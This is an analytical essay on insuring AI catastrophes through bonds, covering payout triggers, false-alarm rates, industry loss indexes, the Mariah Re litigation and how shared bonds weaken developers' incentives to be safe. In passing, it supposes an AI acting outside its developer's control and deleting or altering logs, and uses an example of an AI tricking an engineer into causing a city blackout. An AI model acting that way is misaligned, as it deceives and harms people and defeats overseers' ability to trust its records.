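Jamaica could not have changed Hurricane Melissa's air pressure, and the US agency that published it had nothing to gain from the payout. Anyone with the contract and the public data could check the result. Cumulus Re is less open because Parametrix designed the trigger, models the risk and applies the formula to its own data, so investors have to trust one firm at every stage. But neither Hannover Re nor the cloud providers control the measurements.

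The pandemic bonds were weaker in this respect. They relied on figures from the World Health Organization, which gets most of its data from governments, and some of those governments stood to receive the money. Madhav and colleagues note that an international body can check the quality of such data but cannot make them independent.

An AI bond could easily be worse than any of these. The developer runs the model, keeps the logs, writes the incident reports and receives the payout. Trout and colleagues worry about the information gap's effect on the bond's price. If the trigger relied on the developer's own data, the gap would affect the payout decision too. If the event were an AI acting outside its developer's control, the AI might have altered or deleted the logs.

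The safest measurements are made outside the developer's systems, such as utilities' records of power cuts or a monitoring firm's records of outages. If the trigger has to use internal logs, the developer could send copies to an independent custodian as the model produces them. Later changes would be visible, but the developer could still leave something out at the start. The contract could require two sources to agree before the bond pays.

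Honest behaviour can also change the data. Madhav and colleagues point out that a country with epidemic cover may look harder for cases and so find more. A developer whose bond paid for unauthorised access would have a similar reason to search its logs more thoroughly. This would be good for safety, but investors would face more payouts than they had priced in, even if the models had not become more dangerous. The contract should keep the detection method the same for the whole term, or adjust the threshold when the method improves.

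### How often the alarm would be false

Suppose that a measurement catches 70% of covered catastrophes and, like the imperfect trigger in the first section, gives a false alarm in 1% of the years without one. The yearly chance of a payout on the example bond is then

0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.38%

False alarms make up 41% of those payouts, and the developer has no cover for three catastrophes in ten.

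A second measurement can improve one of these figures only by making another worse. The table assumes two equally accurate measurements with independent errors.

| When the bond pays | Yearly chance of a genuine payout | Yearly chance of a false alarm | Share of payouts that are false | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement passes its threshold | 1.40% | 0.98% | 41% | $11.9 million |
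| Both of two measurements pass | 0.98% | 0.01% | 1% | $4.9 million |
| Either of two measurements passes | 1.82% | 1.95% | 52% | $18.9 million |

Requiring both measurements almost eliminates false alarms, but the bond misses about half of the catastrophes. The pandemic bonds took this approach, with several conditions instead of two. Accepting either measurement catches 91% of catastrophes, but more than half of the payouts are false. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, since one faulty log or one government order could affect both measurements. A second measurement would then make less difference than it does in the table.

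A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be too low. A simple trigger based on withdrawals and one based on unauthorised access would both have given false alarms in 2026. If the rate were 10%, the bond would pay out in 11.2% of years, and seven in eight payouts would be false. The expected loss would be $56 million a year, more than any developer would sensibly pay to insure against a 2% risk.

Investors would need about 300 catastrophe-free years without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below 1% a year. Five developers with identical triggers would together take 60 years to provide that record, and their models would be very different by then. Investors would also lack the kind of simulations used for hurricane bonds, so they would have to rely on invented scenarios, which can expose a badly drafted trigger but cannot show how often it would fail.

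The contract could make false alarms less costly instead. Madhav and colleagues suggest requiring proof of loss before releasing the money, or putting unspent money into a fund for disasters that the trigger missed. If the developer had to return any payout it did not need for covered losses, investors' expected loss would fall from $11.9 million to about $7 million a year. But someone would then have to establish what the losses were and whether AI had caused them, which is the slow work a parametric trigger is meant to avoid.

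## Paying when losses across the industry pass a threshold

Insurers add up their claims after every large disaster, whether or not a catastrophe bond depends on the total. An index trigger uses that total, so the sponsor doesn't have to wait for a court to decide what it owes. Property insurers have long had such totals for storms, but nobody appears to publish the total for AI losses that an AI version would need.

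### How an agency builds the total

Property Claim Services (PCS), part of the data company Verisk, and its predecessors have estimated American insurers' catastrophe losses since 1949. Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* describes the method. PCS first decides whether an event counts as a catastrophe, which in the United States means it is likely to cause more than $25 million of insured damage and affect a significant number of insurers and policyholders. PCS then asks insurers in each affected state how much they have paid and how much they have set aside for claims still to come. It tries to reach insurers that together collect at least 70% of the premiums in each state and estimates losses for the rest of the market.

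For homes and cars, PCS mostly scales up the losses that insurers report. In Verisk's example, insurers with 80% of the personal property market report losses of $1 billion, so PCS estimates the whole market's loss at $1 billion ÷ 0.8, or $1.25 billion. Commercial property is harder to estimate. Insurers with 58% of that market report $1.3 billion, which would scale up to $2.24 billion, but PCS's estimate is $1.6 billion. Commercial losses are few and large, so the insurers that didn't report may have no comparable losses. AI losses would probably resemble commercial ones, so an AI index would depend heavily on the agency's judgement.

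PCS usually publishes its first estimate about two weeks after a catastrophe. For larger events it repeats the survey, and it generally closes the estimate when two surveys in a row produce the same result. Closing the estimate took four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 for Hurricane Katrina, partly because PCS kept the Katrina estimate open while class actions were pending. The total excludes uninsured damage. It also excludes reinsurance payments, because including them would count the same loss twice.

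### From storms to cyberattacks

Cyber losses are closer to AI losses, and two agencies count them. PERILS, a Swiss company, runs an index of American cyber losses with CyberAcuView, an organisation that leading cyber insurers formed in 2021. CyberAcuView collects the insurers' figures, and both organisations approve the total. To be included, an event must cost more than $500 million and affect more than one insurer and more than one policyholder. The first estimate can come up to six months after the event ends, and quarterly updates can continue for three years. PCS has a competing index, which is global and has a $250 million threshold.

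The PERILS index began in September 2023. That December, the reinsurer Swiss Re used it for a $50 million catastrophe bond called Matterhorn Re, which covers Swiss Re until the end of 2026. The bond pays if a single cyber event costs American insurers at least $9 billion, according to Artemis. Before the sale, Artemis reported that the bond's modelled chance of paying anything was 2.228% a year, close to the 2% in the example bond, and that its expected loss was 1.721%. Investors received a coupon of 12%, about seven times the expected loss. Of the nine cyber catastrophe bonds issued in 2023 and 2024, seven had indemnity triggers and only Matterhorn Re had an index trigger, according to Johansmeyer's *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital*.

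No event has tested the bond. When the index began, no cyber event since 2019 had cost insurers even $500 million, although the NotPetya malware of 2017 would have done so, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*. Willard (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* that estimates of insurers' losses from a Microsoft 365 outage in late 2026 ran from $100 million to $1 billion. Even the highest estimate is a ninth of Matterhorn Re's attachment point. The range also shows how uncertain early figures are, since it left unclear whether the outage was large enough for the PERILS index to include.

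The same indexes support industry loss warranties, which are reinsurance or derivative contracts that pay when an industry's losses pass a threshold. Swiss Re bought the first one that protects a reinsurer against cyber losses, according to Insurance Journal's *Swiss Re Buys Cyber Market's 1st Retrocession ILW, Brokered by Gallagher Re* (2024). Evans's *Lockton Re executes ILW covering property cat and cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the broker Lockton Re arranged what it believes is the first warranty to cover both cyber and property catastrophes. An AI index might first be used in such a contract, because two companies can sign one without selling securities to the public.

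### When the total changes

Agencies keep revising their totals long after the event. In April 2026, PERILS (2026) issued its final estimate for the January 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto peninsula and changed its figure for Hurricane Melissa. In November it raised its estimate for a group of European thunderstorms to €3.6 billion (Willard, 2026, *PERILS lifts insured loss estimate for SCS Raphaela to EUR 3.6bn*).

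Suppose the example bond pays in full once insured AI losses from one event reach $2 billion. The agency's first estimate, six months after a catastrophe, is $1.8 billion, and its final one, a year and a half later, is $2.1 billion. The developer waits two years for its $500 million. If the estimates were reversed, the developer would receive $500 million and later learn that it was owed nothing.

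Walkers' *Constructs in industry loss cat bonds* (2024) explains that the payout in that case goes into a separate account, from which the sponsor draws as it shows losses of its own. If the agency later lowers its estimate, the money returns to the investors' collateral, and the sponsor must replace anything it has already drawn. An established insurer can replace the money, but a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe can't, and it would be cruel to ask victims to give compensation back. An AI bond should therefore release money only when the estimate is final or exceeds the threshold by a wide margin.

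The contract must also say when to hold collateral past the bond's planned end. Industry-loss bonds multiply the latest estimate by a factor that shrinks over time, because early estimates have more room to grow. With invented factors of 1.5 after six months and 1.05 after two years, an estimate of $1.8 billion would count as $2.7 billion at six months, and the collateral would stay locked. If the estimate hadn't changed by two years, it would count as $1.89 billion, and investors would get their money back. Designers of storm bonds can set these factors from past revisions to loss estimates, but there are no such revisions for AI.

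Investors earn little while they wait. According to Walkers, sponsors typically pay about 0.1% a year on collateral they will probably receive, 0.5% when losses are approaching the threshold, and 2.5–3% when the outcome is unknown or the money will probably go back to investors. On $500 million, 0.5% is $2.5 million a year, compared with $60 million for a 12% coupon.

### Two pages about Kansas

A revision can also change a payout without changing the total. That happened with Mariah Re, a tornado bond whose investors lost $100 million in 2011, and the investors' side sued. The case ended before trial, so Sullivan (2014), in *Mariah Re Ltd. v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co*, took the facts from the complaint and assumed they were true.

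PCS supplied the loss figures, and AIR Worldwide put them into the bond's formula. AIR multiplied each state's loss by a payout factor, which was higher if the storm had struck a metropolitan area there. AIR judged this from PCS's bulletins about the storm. If a bulletin named even one place in a metropolitan county, AIR applied the higher factor to the whole state's loss.

A storm crossed the Midwest from April 3 to 5, 2011. PCS's bulletin of April 5 listed Kansas among the affected states but named no towns there. On November 2, PCS published its final estimate of $1.355 billion, including $710 million for Kansas, and said it would do no more surveys. The next day it inserted two pages into the April bulletin, listing Kansas towns, their populations and the hail or wind each had. Some of the towns were in metropolitan counties. AIR applied the higher factor to all $710 million, which was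 enough to use up the rest of the collateral.

The investors objected, but American Family collected the money. In 2013, liquidators acting for Mariah Re sued American Family, PCS and AIR. They argued that PCS had departed from its normal practice by changing a bulletin after the final estimate, had backdated the new pages to April, and had failed to send subscribers the usual email. They also argued that AIR should have ignored the pages because they appeared a day after the contract's deadline for changes.

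Judge Sullivan rejected every claim. PCS's contract gave it wide discretion, required it to correct mistakes, and didn't forbid later additions to a bulletin. AIR's contract required it to use the latest bulletins. The deadline applied only to changes in the industry's total loss, which was $1.355 billion both before and after PCS added the pages. The judge dismissed the case without letting the liquidators amend it. In *Mariah Re Ltd. Ex Rel. Varga v. American Family Mutual Insurance* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal "for substantially the reasons stated by Judge Sullivan", so no court had to determine why PCS added the pages.

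The investors lost because their contract fixed the total on November 2 and left the classification open. Classification would matter much more in an AI index, since the agency would have to label each event as AI or not AI. The contract should set one deadline for both the label and the total, require notice to both sides of any change, and send disputes about the label to the expert panel. A court will probably enforce whatever the contract allows the agency to do, even if investors find it unfair.

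### Which losses to count

An AI index could count court awards, all economic losses or insured losses, and the totals can differ widely. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement had nothing to do with a catastrophe, but the full amount would have counted in an index of awards and settlements. It would have added little or nothing to an index of insured losses, because Anthropic agreed to pay it from its own balance sheet, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

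An index of court awards would have the same delays and problems with settlements as a court-judgment trigger. It would also depend on a handful of cases, so one jury could move the total past the threshold.

Economic losses come closest to measuring the harm people suffer, but nobody audits them. Even estimates of insured losses from the Microsoft outage varied tenfold, so estimates of all economic losses would be a poor basis for transferring $500 million.

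Insured losses are easier to add up because insurers keep records of them. An index based on them would have to include policies held by victims and by businesses that use AI, because the developers' own cover is too small. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. If five developers each had that much and claimed all of it, the total would be $1.5 billion, short of a $2 billion threshold.

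### Why the total could be too low

Insurers are removing AI coverage from many of the policies that such an index would count. Verisk's standard exclusions for generative AI took effect on January 1, 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. More than 60 insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed wording that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, obtained permission but has no current plans to apply them.

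An exclusion doesn't make a disaster any less harmful. The business or its victims bear the loss, and the claim disappears from the index.

Insurers would record other AI losses as other kinds of claim. Leung and colleagues use the term "silent AI exposure" for the possibility that an insurer has to pay for a loss AI helped to cause under a policy written without AI in mind. A fake video of an executive may lead to a claim on a crime policy, and an invented legal citation may lead to a claim on a professional negligence policy. An insurer can pay either claim without recording that AI was involved.

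Suppose the blackout from the earlier example, in which an AI tricks an engineer into cutting power to a city, causes $10 billion in losses. The table uses invented figures to show how little of those losses an index might include.

| | Amount removed | Left in the index |
|---|---|---|
| All economic losses | – | $10 billion |
| Losses that nobody had insured | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Liability claims barred by AI exclusions | $2 billion | $3 billion |
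| Claims paid without an AI label | $2 billion | $1 billion |

The index shows $1 billion after a $10 billion disaster, so a bond with a $2 billion threshold pays nothing. The first deduction, for uninsured losses, may be far too small. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, notes that some commentators put the uninsured share of cyber losses above 99%. At that rate, less than $100 million of the $10 billion could enter the index. Pain also warns that cyber policies differ in how they exclude war and failures of critical infrastructure, which include blackouts.

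The missing labels are the easiest part to fix. The panel could decide once whether the event involved AI, and the agency could then count every insured claim from it, however the insurer had labelled the claim. PCS made a similar change for cyber in 2018, when it began to include losses under policies that did not mention cyberattacks, starting with NotPetya (Insurance Journal, 2018). With this change, the index in the table would show $3 billion and the bond would pay. The PERILS index counts only policies that expressly cover cyber losses, so the choice of agency alone could decide whether a bond pays.

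Exclusions are harder to correct for, partly because they will spread during the bond's term. If they barred $4 billion of claims instead of $2 billion, even a fully labelled index would show only $1 billion. The same blackout could release $500 million in the bond's first year and nothing in its third, even though AI was no safer. Storm bonds partly solve a similar problem. Each year, the modelling firm raises or lowers the attachment point as the amount of insured property changes, so that investors keep roughly the same risk. An AI bond could lower its threshold as exclusions spread, but whoever adjusted it would need to know how much AI cover remained across thousands of policies.

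A simpler rule would be to count claims that insurers refuse only because of an AI exclusion. Insurers have records of the claims they refuse, but the count would be incomplete because a business that knows its policy excludes AI may not bother to claim.

### The attribution dispute that remains

Reti and Weil write in AI Frontiers that an index "avoids company-specific attribution disputes". This is true when calculating the total loss. If AI agents from two developers attack a bank together, the agency can add the bank's claim to the index without deciding whose agent caused more of the loss, one of the hardest questions in the earlier table of cases.

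The agency or the panel must still decide whether the loss was an AI loss. Suppose criminals break into 400 companies using malware that an AI partly wrote and passwords bought from a dishonest employee, and insurers pay $2.4 billion. If this counts as an AI loss, the index shows $2.4 billion and the example bond pays $500 million. Otherwise both amounts are zero. The agency or the panel needs the wording discussed earlier, such as material contribution, to decide this, just as a court does.

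Cyber insurers already have an agency that classifies events by cause. In October 2024 the American cyber index expanded to cover accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and PERILS and CyberAcuView now jointly label each event as intentional or unintentional according to its primary cause (PERILS, 2024). This is a useful model because it requires one decision per event instead of one per claim. Investigators can usually tell an attack from a faulty update, but they will often find it harder to tell how much an AI contributed to an attack, especially once most criminals use AI for routine work. If any use of AI were enough for an event to count, the index would gradually become a general cyber index, and investors would bear much more risk than they had priced.

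A respected panel's ruling that AI contributed to a disaster could also reduce the losses that the index counts, because insurers with AI exclusions would have a better argument for refusing claims. Boston's businesses feared the same effect from an official finding of terrorism. In the blackout example, insurers might pay claims for months, then start refusing them after the panel's ruling, and the index would fall. The panel could state that its ruling applies only to the bond, but insurers could still cite its evidence in court. This is another reason to count claims that insurers refuse because of an AI exclusion.

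### Five developers are not a market

An index suits a storm bond because a storm's losses fall on many insurers at once. The index is therefore a fair guide to what a typical insurer lost, and no single insurer can change it much. For example, if a hurricane costs the industry $10 billion and an insurer with 2% of the market loses $200 million, doubling that insurer's loss would raise the total by only 2%.

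Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Reti and Weil imagine five of them sponsoring bonds together, each paying about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Suppose that one developer's model causes $1.9 billion of insured losses in a disaster and the other four contribute $100 million between them. That developer then accounts for 95% of the index, so the index works almost like an indemnity trigger for it but barely tracks the losses of the other four.

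The effect on a bond with one sponsor would be large. If each of the five developers has an independent 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and any one catastrophe is enough to pass the threshold, the yearly chance of a payout is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

The expected loss on the example bond rises from $10 million to $48 million a year. About four in five payouts would follow a catastrophe that the developer's own model had not caused, so the developer would be paying mainly for protection against its competitors' failures.

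A shared bond spreads that cost over all five sponsors, but they must then divide the payout. If each receives $100 million, the four developers that did not cause the catastrophe collect a total of $400 million. If the full $500 million goes to the developer responsible, someone has to decide which developer that was, which is the dispute the index was meant to avoid. Requiring each sponsor to prove its own loss, as Walkers says industry-loss bonds generally do, would prevent windfalls. But a developer's loss is usually its liability to victims, and establishing that may require a settlement or a judgment.

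The money therefore has to go straight to victims for the index to work without establishing which developer was responsible, because victims need compensation just as much whoever built the model. The next section covers the separate problem of whether developers would be as careful under this arrangement.

With so few companies, one might also be able to influence the total. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the businesses they insure. Suppose the index stands at $1.95 billion and includes claims paid by captives. A developer that sponsored its own $500 million bond could push the index past the threshold by having its captive pay victims an extra $50 million in settlements. The agency should leave out payments by captives, or count them only up to the amount an independent reviewer considers reasonable.

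### Who would keep the count

An AI index would need an agency that could collect loss figures from insurers across many kinds of policy, including cyber, crime, property and professional liability. The agency would need to know how much cover each insurer had sold to scale the reported losses up to the whole industry. It should also have no financial interest in the result.

PCS comes closest, with a cyber index that is global, includes accidents and counts losses under policies that don't mention cyber. However, in cyber and other newer markets, PCS relies less on a full survey and more on asking a panel of insurers, reinsurers, brokers and investment funds what they think the industry has lost. Verisk's guide describes PCS's use of this approach in Asia as "a subjective process". Some funds on the panel could own the bond whose payout depends on the answers, so an AI bond's contract should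 exclude them from the panel.

PERILS and CyberAcuView have direct access to American cyber insurers' figures, but their index would miss a factory fire or a wrongful death claim. The index initially covered only American losses, though PERILS planned to extend coverage to Britain and the rest of Europe (Adler, 2025, *Perils to track cyber incident losses in UK and Europe*). Both indexes require losses at more than one insured company, so a catastrophe at a single power grid operator might not qualify however much it cost.

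CSIS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems. The database would help a panel recognise AI events and give insurers some of the data they lack. A trigger would still need the total that insurers paid for each event, which a list of incidents does not provide.

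A catastrophe bond used the PERILS index within about three months of the index's launch, so an agency could act quickly once insurers agreed to share their figures. But cyber insurance had by then taken roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers already knew which policies to count. For AI, insurers could start by recording on every large claim whether an AI system was involved and whether an exclusion applied. An agency could publish the totals for two or three years before any bond relied on them. Those years would probably not include a catastrophe, but they would show whether different insurers classified similar claims the same way.

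## How a shared index changes developers' incentives to be safe

When a catastrophe bond pays out, investors bear the loss instead of the developer, which gives the developer less reason to be careful. Sharing a bond with an index trigger weakens that incentive further, because the coupon each developer pays depends partly on what its rivals do. Writing in AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil acknowledge this weakness but think charging safer developers less could offset some of it.

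### What a developer still has to lose

In *AI Risk Bonds*, the earlier proposal in which each developer writes its own trigger, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) expect developers to be more careful because investors will demand a higher yield for riskier AI systems. The pressure comes from the yield because the loss of principal hurts only the investors and happens after the disaster.

A developer bears the consequences of its own risk through the coupon, the losses that the bond doesn't cover, its reputation and the price of its next bond. The coupon is a weak incentive to be safe if the contract fixes it for three years, since a developer may release several new models in that time. It could sell the bond, release a riskier model the following month and pay nothing extra until it needed a new bond.

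Uncovered losses matter more when the bond is small. Suppose a catastrophe leaves the developer owing $2 billion. The example bond pays $500 million, so the developer still bears three quarters of the cost. If the bond paid $2 billion, the developer would bear none. Trout argues more generally that moral hazard depends mainly on how much cover the policyholder has.

Very large disasters are an exception. A developer with $10 billion of assets can't pay more than $10 billion, whether its victims are owed $12 billion or $30 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A bond that covers only losses above $10 billion doesn't weaken the developer's incentive to be safe, because the developer would never have paid those losses, and a coupon that rises with risk strengthens that incentive. Trout uses similar reasoning in the nuclear-style plan described earlier to set the liability cap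 well above what developers could pay. Few developers would buy this cover unless a law required it, since it protects victims far more than it protects the developer.

No bond covers the lost customers or new regulation a developer would face after a catastrophe, but its competitors would share that damage. After the Three Mile Island accident, the whole American nuclear industry faced a public and regulatory backlash. Trout expects AI developers to cut corners partly because their rivals would bear much of the harm to the industry's reputation.

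After a payout, investors might charge more for the next bond, though they don't always stay away. Jamaica's replacement bond attracted more investors than the one that paid out in full after Hurricane Melissa. But investors had no reason to blame Jamaica for a hurricane, and they would probably be less forgiving of a developer whose own model had caused the loss.

Investors could also inspect the developer themselves, but each would gain little. If 25 funds hold equal shares of the example bond, cutting the yearly chance of a payout by one percentage point saves them a total of $5 million a year in expected losses, or $200,000 each. That wouldn't pay for a serious audit of an AI developer.

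Reinsurers behave in much the same way. Doherty and Smetters (2005) studied American property and liability reinsurance in *Moral Hazard in Reinsurance Markets*. Reinsurers made premiums depend on losses and did little or no monitoring when the insurer belonged to a different group. When both belonged to the same group, which made monitoring cheaper, reinsurers monitored the insurer and made little use of loss-based premiums.

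Bond investors are outsiders too, so they would have to rely on price. But catastrophes are too rare for investors to set that price from a loss record. A developer with a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe has a 55% chance of avoiding one for 30 years. A developer with half that yearly risk has a 74% chance, so even 30 years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish them. Investors would need evidence about what the developer does. Trout and colleagues conclude that catastrophe bonds can't replace the standard-setting, underwriting and auditing that produce this evidence.

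### Why an index helps hurricane insurers

Economists usually treat an index trigger as a remedy for moral hazard. Suppose an insurer with 2% of the Florida market avoids $10 million of hurricane claims by inspecting its customers' roofs. If its losses have passed the attachment point of an own-loss bond, investors get the benefit of that $10 million. With an index bond, the payout depends on the whole industry's losses and hardly changes, so the insurer keeps the saving in exchange for accepting basis risk.

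Moral hazard and basis risk both cost the sponsor money. Lee and Yu (2002), in *Pricing default-risky CAT bonds with moral hazard and basis risk*, simulated bond prices and found that each problem lowered them substantially. A lower price means investors are demanding a higher return, so even a careful sponsor pays more if investors expect it to be careless.

An index can also help a careful insurer that can't prove it is careful. Finken and Laux (2009) argue in *Catastrophe Bonds and Reinsurance* that an insurer's current reinsurer can overcharge its low-risk customers because it knows their risk better than other reinsurers do. The others fear that only bad risks will want to switch, so they quote high prices. An index bond gives low-risk customers an alternative, because its investors don't need to know anything about the individual insurer.

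In an earlier version of the model, Brandts and Laux (2005), in *ART versus reinsurance*, show how this limits the price. A low-risk insurer will pay a reinsurer at most

highest acceptable premium = fair premium + expected cost of basis risk

If the fair premium is $10 million and basis risk would cost the insurer $4 million a year, the reinsurer can't charge more than $14 million. In this model, the insurer never issues the bond because the reinsurer always offers a slightly better deal, but the option to issue it still lowers the reinsurer's price.

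An AI developer would get much less from either benefit. Brandts and Laux assume that the insurer is a negligible part of the index, but a developer in an index of five would not be, so an index bond would protect it from its own carelessness much as an own-loss bond would. Although a price that ignores the sponsor's own risk spares a careful developer from proving its safety, it also gives a careless one no reason to improve.

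A measured event similarly weakens a developer's incentive to prevent a disaster, because the developer's safeguards affect whether its model helps to cause the blackout that triggers the bond. But it preserves the incentive to limit harm afterwards, because the payout no longer depends on the damage once the bond has been triggered. If the developer helps to restore power early and so reduces its liability by $50 million, it keeps the $50 million. Under an own-loss trigger, some or all of that saving could go to investors.

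A more detailed index would track each developer's losses more closely. *The basis risk of catastrophic-loss index securities* (Cummins and Lalonde, 2004) simulated hurricane losses for Florida insurers. The larger half of the insurers could protect themselves almost as well with four regional indexes as with contracts based on their own losses. A single statewide index worked only for the largest. An AI index could have separate subtotals for cyberattacks, biological harm and infrastructure failures. But with five developers, each subtotal might contain the losses of only one, which would bring back the moral hazard of an own-loss trigger.

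*Moral Hazard, Basis Risk, and Gap Insurance* (Doherty and Richter, 2002) suggests that a sponsor buy both an index hedge and a second policy covering part of the gap between the index payout and its actual loss. In the paper's model, a sponsor always buys some index cover if it has no transaction costs and the index tends to rise with the sponsor's losses, and it always adds some gap insurance. An AI index bond would have large transaction costs, at least at first. The gap policy is still useful, because it could preserve some of the developer's incentive to be safe by leaving it to pay, say, 30% of each dollar of loss above the index payout.

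### The dilution in dollars

Reti and Weil's formula, which the pricing section examines, sets the coupon at the expected loss plus four to six times the expected loss. With a multiple of five, the coupon is six times the expected loss:

coupon = expected loss + 5 × expected loss

Cutting the yearly chance of a payout by one percentage point therefore saves 6% of the collateral a year, or $30 million for a developer with its own $500 million bond. If five developers share such a bond equally, each saves $6 million a year.

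Suppose a new safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance of a payout by one percentage point. A developer with its own bond would buy it and come out $20 million ahead. A developer with a fifth of a shared bond would lose $4 million by buying it, because $24 million of the $30 million saved would go to its four rivals, who paid nothing for the safeguard.

All of this assumes that investors can see the improvement and trust it. The table shows what happens if they can't. It assumes that a catastrophe leaves the responsible developer owing exactly $500 million, and it ignores the small chance of two catastrophes in one year.

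| Arrangement | Yearly saving from a one-point cut if investors see it | If investors don't see it |
|---|---|---|
| No bond | $5 million | $5 million |
| Own bond | $30 million | Nothing |
| Shared bond that pays the responsible developer's damages | $6 million | Nothing |
| Shared bond that pays each developer $100 million | $10 million | $4 million |

Without a bond, a one-point cut in risk saves the developer $5 million a year in expected damages. The developer's own bond removes that incentive by covering the damages, but can replace it with one six times as large, because the coupon is six times the expected loss. The developer would therefore have as much reason to be careful as it had without insurance if the coupon reflected only a sixth of the reduction in risk. If developers pay equal coupons on a shared bond that covers the responsible developer's damages, the coupon would have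 to reflect five sixths of the reduction. Nobody can measure AI risk that accurately, so such a bond would probably leave developers less careful than no bond, at least for losses they could have paid themselves.

Giving each developer $100 million leaves the responsible one with $400 million to pay, so it keeps more of its incentive to be safe. But it also gives its rivals the windfall described earlier.

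The incentive is even smaller under the estimate of market size in AI Frontiers, in which five developers support a bond with an expected loss of 2% a year. If they are equally risky, each contributes about 0.4 percentage points of that loss. At the same coupon, each pays $12 million a year, and a developer that eliminated its risk would save only $2.4 million of that, because the other $9.6 million pays for its rivals' risk.

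A shared bond with equal coupons resembles the American fund for cleaning up oil spills, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel. A company with an excellent safety record pays the same rate as one with a terrible one. Among forms of insurance, Trout ranks national compensation funds of this kind worst for moral hazard and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

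### Collecting on a rival's failure

Now suppose that one developer has eliminated its own risk but sponsors a $500 million index bond alone, while its four rivals each have a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a payout is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

A developer would receive an average of $39 million a year in payouts, all of them following a rival's failure, even though it might have no losses to cover.

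The developer also has less reason to help its rivals. If its researchers find a flaw in a rival's model that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, reporting the flaw costs the developer $5 million a year in expected payouts. Most companies would probably report it anyway, since a catastrophe would hurt the whole industry, but a bond meant to improve safety shouldn't give them a financial reason to stay silent.

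Paying the money to victims removes the windfall but gives careful developers a reason to leave the shared bond. Suppose one developer contributes 0.2 points to the bond's 2% risk and its four rivals 0.45 points each. With equal shares, all five pay $12 million a year. If investors believed the careful developer's safety claims, it could get $500 million of cover from its own bond for $6 million, so it would have good reason to leave. The remaining four would then pay $13.5 million each, and the safest of them would be the next to consider leaving.

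### Charging each developer for its own risk

Reti and Weil address this with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent safety score for each developer. It is separate from the index of industry losses that triggers the bond. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge, which would be higher for developers with worse safety scores. Reti and Weil would base the score on the work of existing evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits.

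If the score were accurate, it would solve the dilution problem. The total would still be $60 million, but the careful developer above would pay $6 million and the other four $13.5 million each, so none would have a reason to leave. A developer that cut its risk by 0.1 points would save $3 million a year instead of $600,000. The surcharge could also change during the bond's term, so a developer that released a riskier model would start paying more before its next bond. The money could still go to victims without an argument over which developer was responsible, because the score would have set each developer's share of the cost in advance.

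American building codes show that insurers can use prices to reward safety when they can measure it. Insurers grade how rigorously each community enforces its code and set premiums accordingly, and CSIS reports that state and local governments almost always adopt the model codes as a result. An inspector can check a roof against a building code, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure the chance that an AI model will help someone attack a power grid.

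Two legal scholars, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that insurers could measure differences in safety between AI companies, because cyber insurers have struggled to do the same for their customers. Trout accepts that insurers might have to use cruder measures, such as the size of a company's operations and the sectors that use its products. Charging by size would still discourage developers from releasing models too fast or too widely. But it wouldn't reward better safeguards, because two developers of the same size would pay the same.

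A base rate also limits the effect of the score. If half of the coupon were a flat charge, the $3 million saving would fall by about half. A developer might also learn to do well on the tests without becoming safer, and investors would then receive a smaller coupon for the same risk.

Investors therefore have a reason to want accurate scores, and they should choose and pay the firm that produces them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates American cars. Car insurers fund it and lose money if its ratings are wrong. A firm paid by developers would instead have a reason to score them too favourably. AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti* lists Reti as a co-founder of Exona Lab, a start-up that quantifies AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the market for such scores.

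Rival developers know more than most outsiders about where a model's risks lie, so the government scheme Trout proposes would survey them. But developers sharing a bond would each gain by describing their rivals as dangerous. If the total coupon is $60 million, every dollar added to one developer's surcharge is a dollar the others don't pay. The scoring firm could ask rivals for evidence of specific flaws, which it can test, and ignore their overall opinions.

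### Making rivals pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that developers share losses far larger than a coupon. If a developer caused a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay, the law would make the other developers pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that make American insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

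Suppose each of five developers has $10 billion of assets, and one of them causes $30 billion of damage. Under Friedman's plan, that developer pays $10 billion and the other four pay $5 billion each. Cutting one developer's yearly chance of such a disaster by one percentage point therefore saves each of its rivals $50 million a year in expected costs, compared with $6 million under the shared bond. Rivals save more under Friedman's plan because it has no investors to absorb the loss.

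Friedman's plan also deals well with moral hazard. The responsible developer pays until it has nothing left, so it is no better protected than it is today. Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists, because victims bear the losses that a bankrupt developer can't pay. If its rivals bore those losses instead, they would have a reason to intervene, and that reason would grow stronger the more reckless they believed the developer had become.

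However, Friedman is open to making rivals pay before the responsible developer goes bankrupt, for instance if that developer is close to an important safety discovery. This would bring back moral hazard, since a developer could hope to be judged too valuable to fail. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay, which would reduce that hazard.

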